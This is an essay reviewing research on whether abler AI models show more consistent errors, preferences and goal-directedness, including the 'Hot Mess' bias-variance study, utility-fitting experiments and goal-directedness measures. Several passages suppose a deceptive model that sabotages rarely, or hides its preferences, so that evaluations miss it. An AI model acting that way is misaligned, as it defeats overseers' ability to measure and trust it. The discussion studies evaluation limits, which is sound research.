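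He later helped to carry out a study of this kind. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same questions many times and separated the errors that recurred from those that varied. For a numerical answer, the separation works like this:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance is how far its individual answers spread around that average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that outputs 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but its average is 10, so all of its error comes from variance.

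Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The model that always outputs 12 has an error-incoherence of 0, and the one that switches between 8 and 12 has one of 1, or 100 percent. The idea is that a system with the wrong goal would keep missing in the same direction, while a hot mess would miss in a different one each time.

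Because error-incoherence is a share, it can rise while a model becomes less variable:

| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 25% |
| Stronger model | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 60% |

The stronger model has a quarter of the weaker model's error, and its answers vary less from one attempt to the next. It still counts as more incoherent because its squared bias is lower by a factor of 7.5, while its variance is lower by a factor of less than two.

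The effect is even clearer for programming tasks, which Hägele and colleagues score with unit tests, small automatic checks that a program either passes or fails. If a model passes a particular test in a share p of its attempts, its error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). So

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so if a model's pass rate rises from 10 to 90 percent, its error-incoherence does too. This relationship ends only when the model passes every time, because there is then no error left to divide.

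With several tests, improvement can raise or lower error-incoherence. Suppose a model passes test A half the time and never passes test B. Its total error is 1.5 and its total variance is 0.25, so its error-incoherence is about 17 percent. If it learns to pass B every time, its error-incoherence rises to 50 percent. If it instead learns to pass A every time, its error-incoherence falls to 0, because its only remaining error is on B, which it always fails.

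### Reasoning length and model size

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. They used multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers many subjects. They also used 500 programming tasks from SWE-bench and questions about attitudes that matter for safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected.

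They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and took three answers per set, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt. In a check with 100 answers per question, the estimates for the whole benchmark stabilized after about 30 answers per question.

Their most robust finding is that errors became less consistent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. This held for every task and every leading model they tested. A commenter called the result trivial, arguing that harder tasks cause more mistakes and there is no reason for wrong goals to become more common too. But more mistakes don't have to mean more variance, because a model with a misconception can make the same mistake every time. Lower pass rates don't explain the finding either. The models did worse on the longer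 tasks, but that alone would tend to reduce error-incoherence.

Difficulty could still be responsible if hard questions both require more reasoning and produce more varied errors. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. On GPQA, the longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. A critic suggested that a short argument may make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can be found for almost any answer. The comparison doesn't rule this out, so the result may reflect the questions more than the models.

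When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to correct its mistakes.

The results for size are more mixed. The researchers sorted MMLU questions into groups by how long one of the Qwen3 models reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. As the models got larger, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions than on easy ones, where it fell quickly. Error-incoherence therefore fell with size on easy questions and rose on the hardest.

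That rise is small and noisy. Gemma 3, a family of models from Google, became less error-incoherent with size on four of the five groups of questions and slightly more so on the hardest. Meta's Llama 3 did not follow the upward trend on the hardest MMLU questions. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on an online forum, dismisses the upward slopes for Qwen3 as noise and says that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. One of the paper's researchers replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that the link with task length is far more reliable. The researchers' revised blog post fairly describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

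Averaging several answers makes errors more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If a model has a squared bias of 0.10 and a variance of 0.30, its error-incoherence is 75 percent. Averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to 23 percent. So a developer can build a more consistent system from the same model. Averaging is harder for an agent that acts in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

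### Models trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters (the numbers a neural network learns), to imitate a simple optimizer. The optimizer finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. Each model learned to predict the optimizer's next step from its current position, then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points.

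The larger models followed the optimizer's path for longer and ended up nearer the lowest point. Their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence rose. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The forum critique objects that a small model's bias doesn't show that it has the wrong objective. It may stall because it can't work out the right steps. Variance also means something different in this experiment. The models always chose the most likely next symbol, so a given starting point always led to the same result. The results varied only between starting points, whereas in the other experiments they varied between repeated attempts at the same question.

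Both parts of the error shrank as the models in this experiment grew, which supports the convergence claim in one respect. But the researchers trained the models to imitate an optimizer's steps, which is why the larger ones came closer to an optimizer. The result is therefore little evidence about whether systems trained in other ways would do the same.

### Whether error-incoherence measures coherence

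The forum critique gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its tiny error is variance, so its error-incoherence is about 99.9 percent. The critique questions whether this should reassure anyone that the model won't coherently pursue harmful goals. It adds that a rock, or a broken program that gives the same answer to everything, would count as extremely coherent.

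One of the researchers accepted the point about the broken program. They said the measure is undefined for a rock until someone specifies an objective and a way to score the rock against it. They also defended the verdict on the nearly perfect model, arguing that if such a model pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, it wouldn't do so consistently across copies or over time, which would make it less dangerous.

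This reply assumes that inconsistent errors mean inconsistent goals. Suppose a system does a job correctly 99 times and sabotages it the hundredth time. On a single pass/fail test, its error-incoherence is 99 percent, even if the sabotage serves a goal the system has had all along. The researcher said elsewhere that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently cause an outcome people didn't want. That is true if the system misbehaves on most of the attempts investigators measure, but a careful deceiver would avoid that.

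Consistent errors are also weak evidence of a goal. A student who always forgets to carry the one makes the same kind of mistake on every exam without wanting to get the answers wrong. And varied behavior can be good strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always chooses rock is easy to beat, so the best policy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random. A test that treated one choice as the right answer would record this strategy as variance.

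*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) raises a more technical problem. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version of the split based on logarithms of probabilities instead of squared errors. When a model gives one definite answer per attempt, this version treats the most common answer almost as though it were the model's only view. If c is the share of attempts with the correct answer and m is the share with the most common answer, then approximately

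error-incoherence = (1 − m) / (1 − c)

When the most common answer is correct, m equals c and the result is 100 percent. A model that gets a question right in 29 of 30 attempts therefore has the same error-incoherence on that question as one that gets it right in 16. With squared errors, error-incoherence would be 97 and 53 percent, assuming the wrong attempts all give the same answer. The logarithmic version therefore moves a model's score toward 100 percent for every question where its most common answer is right but some attempts are wrong.

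This is a reason to distrust the exact percentages and to be careful about comparing models whose accuracy differs, but it doesn't overturn all of the results. In the main experiments with leading commercial models, the researchers asked for a probability for each option instead of a single answer, so the approximation doesn't apply directly. They also report similar patterns with single answers and with squared errors.

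Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys contain no mistakes. If a key is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer will be marked wrong every time, and this will count as bias. Strong models make few other errors on easy questions, so even a small number of wrong keys could make their errors look more consistent than they are.

The researchers changed some of their wording in response to the criticism. One of them said "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They had not studied, for instance, how many errors a model makes or whether its errors within one long attempt are related. *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence", though its abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still has "incoherence". In the blog post, they changed "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't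 imply errors will be more coherent", which is closer to what they measured.

### How an ideal agent would make mistakes

When an ideal agent is wrong, it is usually wrong in the same way each time. In the coin game, the player who wrongly suspects that the coins favor heads would guess 2 every time they faced the same choice with the same beliefs. An ideal agent's errors on repeated attempts at one question are therefore all bias, except when options are tied or the game rewards unpredictability.

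So the behavior claim predicts that a model's answers should vary less as it becomes more capable. Testing this requires measuring the amount of variance rather than its share of the error. On MMLU, the larger Qwen3 models had less variance and less bias, which fits the prediction. The test isn't circular, because the researchers compared models by parameter count, which doesn't depend on how the models answer.

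The results give less support to a stronger prediction, that a highly capable system's mistakes will look like those of an ideal agent with a false belief or the wrong goal. This would require variance to fall faster than bias. On the hardest questions, variance seems to have fallen more slowly than bias, though the trend is too noisy to be conclusive.

Selection pressure doesn't clearly favor either more or less consistent errors. With squared errors, a given amount of variance adds as much to the total error as the same amount of squared bias. Training to reduce the total therefore puts pressure on both, but no special pressure to reduce variance first. One of the researchers made a similar point when a critic objected that AI companies work hard to make models reliable over long projects. The researcher replied that the companies are trying to reduce the overall error and don't put meaningful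 pressure on how it divides into bias and variance.

Accuracy also complicates the prediction that variance will fall. A model that is right every time can't vary, so part of the fall in variance just restates the rise in accuracy. To find out whether capable models are more consistent in any further sense, an investigator has to compare models that fail equally often. One way would be to give each model tasks that it completes half the time on average, as METR does when it estimates a 50% time horizon. A model with consistent failures would complete some of these tasks every time and the others never, while one with inconsistent failures would complete each task about half the time. If the convergence claim is right about the remaining errors, more capable models should come closer to the first pattern.

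*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures several kinds of consistency separately from accuracy, though it doesn't make this comparison. In the models it covers, reliability improved less than accuracy did. Even the leading models did not reliably become more consistent in their outcomes on both benchmarks. From one run to the next, agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions but in a different order, and the amount of computation they used varied a great deal. Recent leading models violated their constraints far less often, and their stated confidence generally matched their accuracy better.

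An ideal agent could show some of this variation. If it needs to read two files and the order makes no difference, it loses nothing by varying the order. Large swings in the amount of computation are harder to reconcile with an ideal agent, since computation takes time and money. The uneven progress on outcomes is the most direct problem for the convergence claim, because an agent that completes a task on one run and fails it on the next had the ability to complete it.

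Consistency is even weaker evidence for the mechanism claim. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hägele and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models at the recommended temperature of 0.6. At a temperature of zero, a model would, in principle, give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but it would have no more of a goal than before.

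Whether errors become more consistent also depends on which tasks people give to better models. If people keep using them for the same tasks, the results suggest both bias and variance will shrink. But people give better models longer tasks, and on longer tasks a larger share of the error comes from variance. A newer model could therefore vary less than an older one on every task they have in common, and still fail less predictably in the work people use it for. The main experiments used models from the summer of 2025, so they can't show whether later models still follow this pattern.

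## Whether abler people and models have more consistent preferences and goals

Consistent errors are weak evidence of a consistent goal, so some researchers measure preferences and the pursuit of goals directly. Economists developed the oldest of these methods to study shoppers.

### Testing choices for a utility function

If a shopper buys one basket when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they like the first at least as much. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit on each of two days:

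| | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Basket | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | $10 | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | $10 | $8 |

On Monday the shopper could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining $2 on more fruit, so they seem to prefer Monday's basket. On Tuesday they could have bought Monday's basket and more fruit, so they seem to prefer Tuesday's. If the shopper always prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both choices.

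The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out all such circles, including longer ones. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) states it as follows. If a chain of choices reveals that someone prefers basket x to basket y, then

(cost of x at the prices when they bought y) ≥ (amount they spent on y).

Suppose a shopper buys one basket of goods on Monday when she could have afforded a second, then buys the second for $10 on Tuesday. To satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference, Monday's basket would have had to cost at least $10 on Tuesday, but it cost only $8. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies this axiom exactly when some utility function that always increases with more goods can explain it. If the function didn't have to increase, indifference between all baskets would explain any choices.

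Afriat also proposed an index of how badly someone violates the axiom. The index counts another basket as affordable only if it costs no more than a share e of what the person spent. The person's score is roughly the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, they disappear as soon as e drops below 0.8, so the shopper scores 0.8. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) calls this index the most common measure of how close choices come to perfect rationality, and interprets a score of 0.9 as 90 percent efficiency.

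A high score doesn't require much intelligence, since someone who spends everything on apples whatever the prices scores a perfect 1. The score also depends on which budgets the test uses. If prices stay the same and only the amount of money changes, nobody who spends it all can violate the axiom.

### Consistency and wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a large test of this kind in *Who Is (More) Rational?* The sample was 1,182 Dutch households, according to *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post about the research. According to the paper's appendix, each person made 25 decisions about how to divide tokens between a blue account and a red one. A computer chose the terms at random each time. In one round, a person might be able to put 60 tokens in blue, 100 in red, or some mixture in between. Only one account would pay out, and each had an equal chance.

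Choi and colleagues found that people with higher incomes and more education chose more consistently. After controlling for income, education and family structure, they found that a household whose consistency score was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more wealth. Also controlling for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results changed this difference little.

The experiment measures consistency separately from wealth, since the way a person divides tokens doesn't guarantee that they are rich. But wealth is a poor measure of ability, since people also inherit it or get lucky. Education is a somewhat better measure, and its link with consistency modestly supports the convergence claim. Choi and colleagues also interpret consistency as a decision-making ability that applies in many areas of life. This may be right, but anyone who defines ability that way cannot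 use the experiment to test whether abler people are more consistent.

Consistent choices in this experiment can also be bad ones. Someone who put every token in the blue account would get a perfect consistency score. In the round with 60 blue or 100 red tokens, they would be choosing an even chance of 60 over an even chance of 100.

### Intelligence and thinking biases

*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many well-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These included the sunk-cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it, and the preference for sure outcomes that leads people to violate expected utility theory, as in the Allais paradox. On these tasks, people with higher ability were no closer to an ideal agent.

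In a further experiment, abler people did avoid some other biases, including probability matching. Suppose a light is red 70 percent of the time and green 30 percent, in random order. Many people guess red about 70 percent of the time, which makes them right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent of rounds. Always guessing red would make them right in 70 percent. This result fits the convergence claim, but the two scales are less separate here, because working out the best guess is a small reasoning problem like those in ability tests.

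The link between intelligence and consistency also depends on the design of the experiment. In the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, Stanovich's research group explains that many biases are largely independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of a question. For example, one group might read that a treatment saves 200 of 600 patients, while another reads that 400 of the 600 die. Someone who saw both versions could notice that they are equivalent and give matching answers. Intelligence may therefore help people to be consistent mainly when they can see that consistency is at stake. However, many of these participants were university students, and a group with few low scorers tends to produce weaker correlations than the general population would.

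Other evidence is more favorable to a link. Burgoyne (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, cites several studies in which measures of rationality rose with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. Toplak, West and Stanovich, in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, found that the test predicted performance on those tasks better than cognitive ability did. Each question on the test has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The test would be a bad measure of ability for testing the convergence claim, because its scores already depend on resisting a bias.

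So among people, greater ability is linked to more consistency on some tasks but not on others. In the 2023 survey, by contrast, scientists who judged the intelligence and coherence of people, animals and machines by impression reported a clear negative relationship between the two.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The shopping test isn't straightforward to apply to a language model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the theory assumes a single agent with explicit budgets, whereas researchers testing a language model have to treat the prompt as something like a budget and the model's text as the purchase. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, avoided budgets by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes.

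They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 percent fall in global poverty. They then asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer and told them to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. From the answers they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for every event, using the formula

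P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. The better these utilities predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

The main measure of capability was accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Models with higher scores were more decisive and had fewer circular preferences, and utility functions predicted their choices better. Choosing at random between each pair of three options would produce circular preferences 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. For the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent.

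Mazeika and colleagues also tested a property closer to expected utility. If a model assigns a utility to each candidate winning an election, its utility for "a Democrat wins" should equal the average of its utilities for the Democratic candidates, weighted by their chances of winning. The gap between the two tended to be smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.68. MMLU scores therefore account statistically for a little under half of the variation in the gap, so models with similar scores can still differ a good deal.

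One result in the same paper points the other way. When Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or some other sum later, the abler models' choices fit hyperbolic discounting better and exponential discounting worse. An agent with hyperbolic discounting might value a payment at

amount / (1 + 0.5 × months of delay).

A model that discounts hyperbolically might take $100 today over $120 in a month, because the later payment is worth only $80 to it. If both payments were ten months further away, they would be worth about $16.70 and $18.50, so it would plan to wait for the $120. Ten months later, it would switch to the $100. An agent that discounts exponentially never reverses its choice like this. People discount hyperbolically too, and doing so can be reasonable for someone who is unsure whether the later payment will arrive. But if the abler models apply the same curve afresh each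 month, they are less consistent over time than an ideal agent.

### Whether MMLU is separate from consistency

MMLU is by definition separate from the measures of preference, because circular preferences don't lower a model's score. But both tests require a model to read short options and reply with a letter, so a weak model that struggles with this format will do badly on both. If a model answers "A" to everything, Mazeika and colleagues record a 50-50 split for every pair after swapping the options, and three such pairs have a 25 percent chance of forming a circle. The model then looks incoherent, although it may just be bad at multiple-choice questions.

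Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit differently, as a way for models to express indifference when they have to choose. They point out that utility functions fit the answers much better after averaging over both orders of the options. The better fit supports averaging, but it doesn't show whether a weak model is indifferent or confused. Part of the rise in coherence could therefore come from abler models reading the questions better.

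Some of the rise could also come from better knowledge of what people usually say. The list of events includes receiving $10 and an asteroid that devastates the Earth, and a model can learn that people prefer the $10 without having any goals of its own. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and they suspect that overlapping training data is one cause.

In the same paper, researchers had a language model answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each set of answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. Changing the prompt could evidently produce quite different rankings, so a coherent set of answers may describe the character a model is playing rather than the model's own preferences.

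The internal activity of larger models also provides some evidence. Simple statistical tools could use it to predict an event's utility almost as well as the fitted utilities did. The network therefore contains this information, but it may not use it to choose its actions.

### Whether preferences survive rewording

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results depended on wording by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typos, relabeling the options and placing questions after long programming logs. The utilities stayed similar. But the researchers report these checks for two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which aren't enough to show whether more capable models are more stable under rewording.

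The most contentious result was that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries far more than in others. A critic reran part of the experiment with the released code. After changing the question to state what the model would give up with each choice, the critic found much weaker preferences between nations and religions. The critic thought the rankings were more reliable than the numerical exchange rates.

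The critic also explained why a model might misread the original question, which presents the options as observations about the world. Hearing that doctors saved someone from malaria in the United States could be bad news, because it suggests an outbreak. A model that ranks this event low might be reasoning about the outbreak rather than the value of American lives.

One of the researchers replied that they had already added the phrase "who would otherwise die" to some questions, to check that differences in health care weren't affecting the answers. The researcher agreed that the questions should have made it clearer that only one of the two events would happen, but argued that spelling this out describes a different state of the world, so the utilities needn't stay exactly the same. This is a fair defense of the claim that a model is coherent within one set of questions. But it makes the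 claim about a single utility function harder to test, because a defender can attribute any change in the answers to a change in the question's meaning. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide which wordings are equivalent before they see the answers.

Related studies have also found instability. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the apparent cultural values in surveys of models belong to the model or come from the survey's design, and whether answers on a few issues predict answers on others. They concluded that such surveys have significant limitations and need systematic checks.

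Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models for amounts of money instead of choices. If a model estimates that someone would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also estimate that $7 would compensate them for swapping the mug for the pen. They concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the models' answers. The models were estimating another person's preferences, so this isn't direct evidence about their own. But the result fits the critic's suspicion that models are more reliable about which option ranks higher than about how much higher.

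### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time, and the share rose with MMLU scores. Another commenter pointed out that this shows agreement between two ways of asking about the same preferences. The model still doesn't have to do anything to get what it prefers.

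Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the two-option test on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The outcome was sometimes one the model had ranked highly, such as saving the lives of a group it favored, and sometimes one it had ranked low. A panel of three language models judged which entry was better without knowing the prize.

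For comparison, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt:

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort instead of no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the models outcomes they preferred made no reliable difference to the quality of their essays. Larger gaps in utility didn't help either, nor did letting the models reason before writing. The models wrote better essays when urged to make an effort, so they had been capable of better work. An expected utility maximizer with the fitted utilities would have done that work to gain an outcome it preferred, unless effort lowered its utility.

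Other explanations are less damaging. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although they didn't ignore the prize altogether, since harmful outcomes made their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, so the models may have reacted only to the wording. A person can also have firm preferences that don't affect the quality of their work. A translator who loves pandas might translate equally well for a wildlife charity and a bank. According to Zhou and Ackerman, another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, found that models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on performance. Consistent answers may therefore carry over to some kinds of action and not others.

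Zhou and Ackerman's figures suggest that the two-option test no longer separates models very well, though comparing consistency with ability was not their aim. Average accuracy ranged only from 93.4 to 95.6 percent. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model, scored 93.6 percent, slightly more than the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. Many of the options specified a number of lives saved, which may have made them easy to rank.

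### Predicting behavior from a utility function

A more direct approach is to watch what an agent does and ask whether a goal explains it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behavior. Their measure compares two predictions. One assumes that the agent is pursuing a utility function U with some degree of skill, and the other assumes that it acts at random. For a single decision, the measure is

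goal-directedness = best average of log P(action | the agent pursues U) − log(1 / number of actions).

"Best" means that the investigator chooses whichever level of skill predicts the behavior most accurately.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the most accurate prediction gives that action a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. A random prediction gives log 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does one that always runs away, because its behavior is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

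When the investigator specifies U in advance, this measure isn't separate from the agent's ability to get U. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent gets the maximum score if it always takes a uniquely best action. In one experiment, they made an agent on a windy grid beside a cliff act at random more and more often, and its score fell toward zero. This is a useful check on the formula, but it provides little evidence about convergence, because random actions make an agent both less able and less predictable.

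A second experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal area. The agents still acted optimally, but their scores fell because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to reach it. Researchers therefore can't compare agents' scores fairly unless the agents face the same environment.

The measure depends less on ability when the investigator searches through many utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behavior. An agent could then fail at its assigned task and still get a high score for steering reliably toward something else. But the investigator has to restrict the search, because if utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every agent that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score, including a creature that always twitches. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only utility functions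 over other things, such as where the agent ends up. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would tell us little.

They tested the measure only in small environments and warn that it may take too much computation in large ones. Calculating it also requires running different agents in the same environment, so a record of behavior alone is not enough.

### Separating ability from its use

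Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures like this one equate goal-directedness with performance. Everitt had worked on the earlier measure himself. The new study defines goal-directedness as an agent's tendency to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

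In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It can measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement is somewhat inaccurate. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully while building them.

Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters. One model measures well enough to average 17 but averages only 16, so its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A second model measures less accurately and could average at most 16. It does average 16, so it scores 1. The two models perform equally well, but the less able one scores higher because it makes full use of its ability.

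The other tasks involved arranging blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building them despite random disruptions, and doing all of this with blocks of unknown height. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no task had more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest.

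The most common failure was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, said it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

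The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. But a model's goal-directedness wasn't closely related to its ability. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was their only job, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement.

Of these studies, the one by Everitt and colleagues best separates ability from goal-directedness. Its formula divides by what the model could have achieved, so greater ability doesn't automatically raise the score, and a close link between the two would have been informative. They found no close link, which counts against the idea that capable models automatically use their abilities more fully. The evidence is limited, though. The two most goal-directed models were also among the newest, eight models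 are too few to establish a trend, and all of them are now old. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before acting, because these often made up the environment's responses.

Everitt and colleagues measure ability on the small tasks, so separating it from goal-directedness also requires assuming that models try harder on those tasks than on the large ones. If a model is equally careless on both, it will look less able than it is and fully goal-directed. A model could also be unable to combine the steps, but the researchers read the reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach.

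A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is incoherent. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short and finish quickly. An agent with a single utility function that rewards both brevity and tall towers might maximize it by stopping after one measurement. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only how models pursue the goal in the prompt.

Everitt and colleagues study what models do, but with goals that other people supply. A high score on their test wouldn't show that a model has a goal of its own, since a perfect instruction follower would also score highly. Mazeika and colleagues look for a single ranking of outcomes that holds across many topics, but mostly in what models say. To combine the two approaches, an investigator could find an outcome that each model consistently ranks highly, give the model a task in which it could promote that outcome at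 the user's expense, and see whether abler models do so more often.

Even this test might miss a model that hides its preferences. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behavior becomes weaker evidence as systems improve, because a system with a different objective may act helpfully while doing so serves that objective. The paper therefore examines models' internal representations as well as their behavior.
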